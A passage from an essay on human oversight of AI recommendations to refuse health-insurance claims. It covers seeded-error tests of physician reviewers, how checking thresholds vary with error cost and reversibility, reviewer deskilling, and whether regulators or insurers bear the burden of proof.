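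Green's proposal concerns government, and a private insurer doesn't answer to a city council. But an insurance regulator could require the same report and hold a public consultation before approving a system that recommends refusals.

Much of Green's argument seems right. A reviewer who sees one case at a time can't easily notice that a system treats older patients worse, and better reviewing wouldn't justify a system that nobody should use. Green adds that effective oversight could make such a system harder to criticise.

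But his evidence is mostly about oversight as organisations practised it, often with no standard for what reviewers had to do. He says the limits of improved oversight are an open question, and he considers it promising to have people make a preliminary decision first. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges the same criticism and tries to work out when oversight is effective. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe. They also want other people to monitor the system's overall behaviour and legal compliance, so that the physician isn't the only safeguard.

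Green's first stage requires evidence that people can oversee the algorithm, and testing reviewers with seeded errors is one of the best ways to get it. An insurer could run the test before launch and repeat it afterwards. If its physicians missed most of the errors, the regulator could refuse to count their review as a safeguard. Green's proposal is therefore compatible with a performance test. The easier tests, such as disclosure and source access, are the most likely to make a bad system look respectable.

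### Accuracy and accountability

Someone who cares mainly about accuracy might say that independence doesn't matter. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than a hundred studies in which humans and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the better one, adding a human tended to reduce performance. This suggests that letting people overrule an accurate system may make the results worse, though not necessarily worse than those of humans working without AI.

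If the AI is more accurate than its reviewers, the honest course would be to automate the decision, tell patients, and give them a good way to contest it. Keeping a reviewer who approves everything would cost money without improving accuracy. To establish that the AI is better at the task, a regulator would need the same checked sample of cases as the performance test. Even then, independent reviewers can be useful if their disagreement leads to a second review instead of automatically overturning the AI's recommendation.

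Others think accountability matters more, because a patient needs somebody to answer for the decision. An experiment suggests that it is hard to separate this from real choice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI left each person with six, four, two or just one of the possible actions, and always left the right one available when there was one. (In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.)

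People with only one action available made better decisions than those with more, but they felt less responsible for the crash. They also felt that they knew less and had less influence on what happened. Accuracy and feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six options.

The participants weren't experts, no real drone was at risk, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. Still, the result fits the common view in philosophy that responsibility requires some control over an outcome and some understanding of it. The physician in variant A can press either button but has little understanding of the case, so holding her accountable for the refusal would give the patient someone to blame who had little chance of getting the decision right. Holding the executives who designed the process accountable would be fairer, and would give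 them a reason to give her the record.

### Higher stakes

A full independent review of every decision would be wasteful. The EU's AI Act already requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the risks, and Green wants stricter proof of an algorithm's reliability when mistakes would be more serious.

Lijo's model gives a rough way to think about how much checking is worthwhile. Let *κ* be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *R* the time it takes to fix, and *c* the cost of missing it, all in minutes of work. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above

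*κ* / (*c* − *R*)

If it takes 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to fix it, and 600 to deal with the consequences of missing it, checking saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the consequences take 6,000 minutes to deal with, that threshold falls to about 0.08%.

The formula also shows why insurers may check too little if left to themselves. Suppose a wrong refusal takes up only an hour of the insurer's staff time, spent on the patient's appeal. With *c* at 60, the threshold is 10%, so the insurer would save no time by checking a system that is wrong one time in ten. The patient's loss of therapy is a much greater harm, but the insurer doesn't bear it. A regulator can correct for this by basing the standard on the harm to the patient.

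An insurer would also need a lot of evidence before it could safely stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, it would have to audit 352 recommendations of the same kind without finding an error. If the stakes were ten times higher, it would need to audit nearly 3,600. These figures come from a simple model that measures everything in minutes, and nobody can precisely convert a patient's chance of walking again into minutes. But they show how quickly the number of audits should rise with the stakes.

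The size of the harm matters, but so does whether someone can undo the mistake, to which Ghanem gives particular weight. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused dental bill a month late with little harm done, but a stroke patient who wins his appeal after a month may already have missed the rehabilitation he needed.

For small, reversible claims, a regulator could allow automatic decisions, audit a sample and give patients an easy way to object. Ghanem predicts that when there are many decisions, this would catch more mistakes than asking someone to approve each one, though nobody has tested this directly. For refusals of rehabilitation or cancer treatment, the physician should read the relevant parts of the record first, and the insurer should measure how well its physicians catch errors. The regulator should decide which claims belong in which group, since an insurer has a reason to classify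 claims as minor.

### More expert reviewers

Specialists need the record as much as other reviewers do, although a leading stroke physician, for example, might reasonably write shorter explanations or take fewer tests on errors of medical reasoning.

A regulator doesn't need a separate pass mark for experts, because a performance test already accounts for expertise. A specialist who catches more seeded errors will score higher. A less experienced physician could reach the same standard by taking longer or referring difficult files to a colleague.

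People can also lose expertise when they mostly approve an AI's work. Ghanem therefore recommends regular practice without the AI and periodic tests of how many errors reviewers catch unaided. The tests would show whether a physician who did well when the insurer hired her can still do the job three years later.

### Who should have to prove it

Green thinks regulators should assume that human oversight doesn't work until an organisation shows that it does. This seems right for an insurer, since it chose to use AI and, unlike a patient, can test its physicians.

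Langer and colleagues worry that if the burden falls on organisations, testing could be too demanding for small businesses, and unclear standards might put them off using AI at all. They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the results aren't clear enough. That would save money, but a good checklist result shouldn't be enough for high-stakes refusals, because the easiest items to check are also the easiest to satisfy on paper.

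A regulator could reduce the cost by preparing one set of seeded cases for many insurers. Each insurer would still have to run them through its own system and give them to its own physicians, since a reviewer who catches one system's mistakes may miss another's. But a small insurer wouldn't have to design the experiment or hire its own researchers.

If an insurer can't show that its reviews work, the regulator could treat its refusals as automated decisions, with whatever restrictions and rights apply to those. Patients with recent refusals could also ask for a new review by someone who reads the record, without having to prove that the original physician missed something.

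Good results across the whole company shouldn't settle an individual complaint, though. If the stroke patient appeals, the insurer should have to show what the reviewing physician read and why she decided as she did. She may have caught 90% of the seeded errors that year without ever opening his therapist's notes.
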